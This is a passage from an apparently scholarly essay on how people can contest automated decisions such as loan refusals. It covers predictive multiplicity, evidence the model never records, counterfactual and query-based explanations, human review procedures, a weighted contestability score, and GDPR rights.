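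Freiesleben and colleagues do not say how high the bound must be to justify a reversal, and a low threshold could put many decisions in doubt. Suppose at least one of ten models would approve 60 of the 210 people refused in the earlier example. If the lender reversed all 60 refusals, it would approve some people whom nine models had turned down. By the same logic, every approval that at least one model opposed would be in doubt. The lender could more sensibly send cases that widely split the models to an employee who can ask for more evidence.

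### Facts that the model never records

The lender's formula uses three features, so it will treat two applicants who match on those features alike, even if only one has large savings. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact outside the recorded features "overruling evidence" if taking it into account would reverse the decision. An applicant who cites such evidence accepts that the lender judged the recorded facts correctly but argues that other facts are also relevant.

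Suppose the applicant has enough savings to cover a year of instalments, and that among past borrowers with similar files, such savings were three times as common among those who repaid as among those who did not. A score of 38 means the odds of repayment are 2 to 1. The savings triple the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%, which is above the lender's 80% threshold. Evidence that only doubled the odds would bring the applicant exactly to the threshold.

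This kind of evidence comes closest to showing that a decision is normatively incorrect, though how close depends on the case. A student flagged for cheating by a classifier can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, which bear directly on something that has already happened. A loan applicant can only show that future repayment is more probable. Some applicants who are mistakenly refused have no evidence to offer, such as one who will repay only because of a later lottery win.

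The argument for considering additional evidence rests on the principle of total evidence, stated by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1947, that beliefs should take account of all the evidence available. Freiesleben and colleagues support this argument with a theorem that the best possible model with extra features makes no more normatively incorrect decisions than the best possible model without them. For the number of errors, this is guaranteed only when the decision threshold is 50%, and it can fail at this lender's threshold of 80%.

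More free evidence cannot raise a lender's expected costs, but it can increase the number of people the lender wrongly refuses. Suppose a default costs the lender four units and a lost customer costs one, and 100 applicants each have an 81% chance of repaying based on the recorded features. The lender approves them all, and 19 default. If the lender then learns about their savings, it can divide them into 50 people with a 98% chance of repaying and 50 with a 64% chance. It now refuses the second group, 32 of whom would have repaid, and one person in the first group defaults. Wrong decisions rise from 19 to 33, while the lender's costs fall from 76 units to 36.

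In practice, the lender has no model that includes savings, so the applicant has to explain how much their savings should count. Applicants will mention only facts in their favour, and a lender that takes the principle seriously could also ask about unfavourable ones. Freiesleben and colleagues think that decision-makers have most reason to consider new evidence when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the person is very uncertain.

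### Enough to start a review

Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, and they accept information other than explanations, such as a measure of the model's uncertainty. They test counterfactual explanations against three ways a decision can go wrong.

**Discrimination.** Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers whose software used a personality test, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. Such a case needs the counterfactual that Behm would have got an interview with a better test result, but that is not enough. Behm also had to connect the result to the disorder and show that the disorder did not affect the work, for which reports from earlier jobs were useful. In other cases the counterfactual may be enough, as with "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview".

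Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on a counterfactual that changes characteristics such as race or sex, even if a smaller change to another feature would also have reversed the decision. Finding one may take many attempts. For example, a model might reject a Black woman, and also reject a white woman or a Black man with the same record, but accept a white man. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

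Counterfactuals are more useful here than they are for Freiesleben and colleagues, mainly because the complaint here is racial discrimination. A model could treat people differently because of their race even if it estimated everyone's probability correctly.

**Failure to generalise.** In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have made this prediction if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern may not hold for him. His diagnosis works like overruling evidence, but to use it he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected, which is a lot to ask of a patient.

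**Errors in data or computation.** Aisha, another invented applicant, is refused a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high. The cause may be a typing error, an old figure or a wrong formula for the ratio. As with the loan applicant's debt, a counterfactual would expose the problem only if it happened to mention the ratio. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank ask her to confirm her record and then rerun the application. Selbst and Barocas had earlier observed that the original proposal for counterfactual explanations gave only one example of a successful challenge, which involved inaccurate or missing data.

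However, a wrong formula would not show up in the record. The theorem about wrong data doesn't cover this error either, since it assumes that the model is correct. To find the error, Aisha would need to see how the bank calculated the ratio, or test the system with figures for which she knew the correct result.

### Letting people question the model

No single counterfactual suits every complaint, so Huang and Grote propose that people choose their own. Each person could query the model a limited number of times. This would make it harder for a decision-maker to disclose only convenient explanations and would let people use what they know about their own lives.

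Replies can be useful even if they say only "approve" or "refuse". An applicant who suspects that the lender has recorded too much debt could enter a debt of 3,000 euros and be refused, then try 1,000 and then 2,000 and be approved both times. After these three queries, they would know that proof of a debt of 2,000 euros or less would be enough.

Many people would not know what to ask. Behm knew about the disorder but may not have realised that it affected the test. Huang and Grote compare this with a patient who cannot say which habit is causing a headache until a doctor asks the right questions. They suggest providing case workers who know law and statistics, and a short document listing the features that matter most to the model on average. The social counsellors in the welfare-fraud study already do part of this work.

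Answering applicants' questions also reveals how the model works. If the lender returned scores, as the what-if proposal implies, applicants could quickly reconstruct its short formula. Answers without scores reveal less per question, but they also hide how close the applicant came to approval. Limiting the number of questions per person would protect a neural network with 400 features much better than a short formula, and applicants could get around the limit by pooling their answers. Answers may also leak information about people in the training data. Huang and Grote add that people who already have advantages will find it easiest to game a system they understand, which could widen inequality. They leave open how much harm is acceptable.

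The lender can avoid most of these risks when the dispute is about a record, because it can rerun the corrected file itself. The risks are harder to avoid when the dispute is about discrimination, because the person may need many answers and has little reason to trust the lender to pick the questions.

### Reviewers and procedures

Evidence has no effect unless someone with the power to change the decision considers it. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats contestability as a property of the whole organisation and of the system's life from design onward. Drawing on 19 publications, it identifies six practices for developing a contestable system and five features of one: safeguards against harmful behaviour, control over decisions, explanations, human review, and tools for outside scrutiny.

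For a refused applicant, the most useful part of Alfrink and colleagues' work is their account of human review. A reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and access to more information than the system provided. The person affected must be able to present arguments and get answers to them. Because reviewers can also be biased, the organisation should compare their decisions with the automated ones. Alfrink and colleagues also warn that appeals shift work onto individuals. Live contact with a decision-maker and representation by third parties can reduce that burden. Published appeals would let people compare their treatment and act together, which individual complaint procedures do not allow.

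One safeguard would use predictive multiplicity before anyone complains. A second system, from outside the organisation, would check each decision and send any it disagreed with to a human reviewer. If the model is secret, a trusted third party could examine it for the person contesting a decision. This would solve part of the problem with queries, because the third party could test hundreds of inputs without passing the answers on.

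Huang and Grote prefer a narrower definition, because showing that an organisation should use a model takes different information from showing that the model misjudged one person. The narrower definition makes it clearer what to send to an applicant, while the broader one covers what happens to the applicant's reply. Most of the publications behind the framework do not rest on tested interventions, and Alfrink and colleagues did not validate it in practice, so it is more useful as a list of things to try than as evidence that they work.

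Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, go further and give systems a score between 0 and 1. An assessor rates eight properties, divides each rating by its maximum and adds up the results with these weights:

| Property | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 |
| Traceability (what the system logs and who can see it) | 0.12 |
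| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 |
| Adaptivity (whether feedback corrects decisions or the model) | 0.10 |
| Auditing | 0.10 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 |
| Quality of explanations, as users rate it | 0.07 |

A hospital system for reading chest X-rays scored 0.551. Patients could not start a challenge, and only technical staff could see the system's logs. In a second case study, a bank explains refusals with phrases such as "high debt-to-income ratio", which it derives from LIME. Applicants cannot test other figures. An internal team handles appeals, which often take more than 30 days.

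The score is a useful checklist, but its weights poorly reflect which evidence can overturn a decision. Replacing a post hoc explanation with a readable model adds 0.15, while opening staff-only logs to applicants adds 0.012, even though a wrong record may be an applicant's best evidence. A system earns no points for letting people test other inputs. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments are subjective, and they let others change the weights or add properties. A version for lenders should count access to the recorded data separately and give it much more weight.

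### Bound only by its own policy

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision against the policy the decision-maker has chosen, so their evidence cannot challenge the policy itself. If the lender demands a 99% chance of repayment, an applicant with a true chance of 95% has no epistemic complaint. Past discrimination can also lower a group's real repayment rate, for example by keeping its members in insecure jobs, and a model that reproduces this rate accurately is epistemically correct. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can have ethical grounds for contesting such decisions, but leave these aside because other researchers already study them. Behm's complaint is ethical, because an employer could sincerely want applicants who do well on personality tests, and the objection is that it should not.

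The account also works best when both sides want the same thing. A lender gains from learning that an applicant will repay, so good evidence should persuade it. That is less certain when a review costs more than the profit on a small loan, or when admitting one mistake would invite many more claims. Huang and Grote instead assume that the decision-maker may prefer the error to stay hidden. This assumption is safer for designing a procedure, because one that works against an unwilling lender will also work with a willing one.

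Standards of reversal still matter in an adversarial dispute, because a lender required only to review a refusal can simply confirm it. An independent reviewer could use the stricter account to decide when confirming the refusal is unreasonable. Proof that a debt was wrong and that correcting it brings the score to 53 is much harder for the lender to dispute than a split among ten models.

### Whether existing rights reach this evidence

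Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all of this evidence. They interpret the right to express a point of view as a right to submit new facts. In their reading, a right to explanation covers anything that helps people understand the decision, including what-if access and information about predictive multiplicity. They also cite Recital 71, under which organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

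The argument is strongest for wrong data, because separate GDPR articles already let people obtain their data and have it corrected. It only half succeeds for overruling evidence, because an applicant with a right to be heard can send in proof of savings, but the GDPR does not specify how much weight the lender must give it. What-if access goes further than the Court of Justice's suggestion about describing changes in a person's data, because the applicant would choose the changes.

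An applicant has the weakest legal claim to evidence of predictive multiplicity. The right of access covers data that an organisation holds, and a lender that trained only one model holds no predictions from others. The applicant would have to persuade a court that the lender must create them, relying partly on a recital that is not binding.

Decision-makers can object that providing the evidence is burdensome, because they would have to train several models to the same standards of accuracy and fairness, reveal part of how their system works, and answer everyone who sends in new facts. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest is meaningless without evidence, and that an organisation that cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. This is a convincing argument for giving applicants their own files, which are easy to send, but a weaker one for requiring a set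 of alternative models. A small lender might have to build those models for a few borderline cases, and would still not know whether the applicant will repay.
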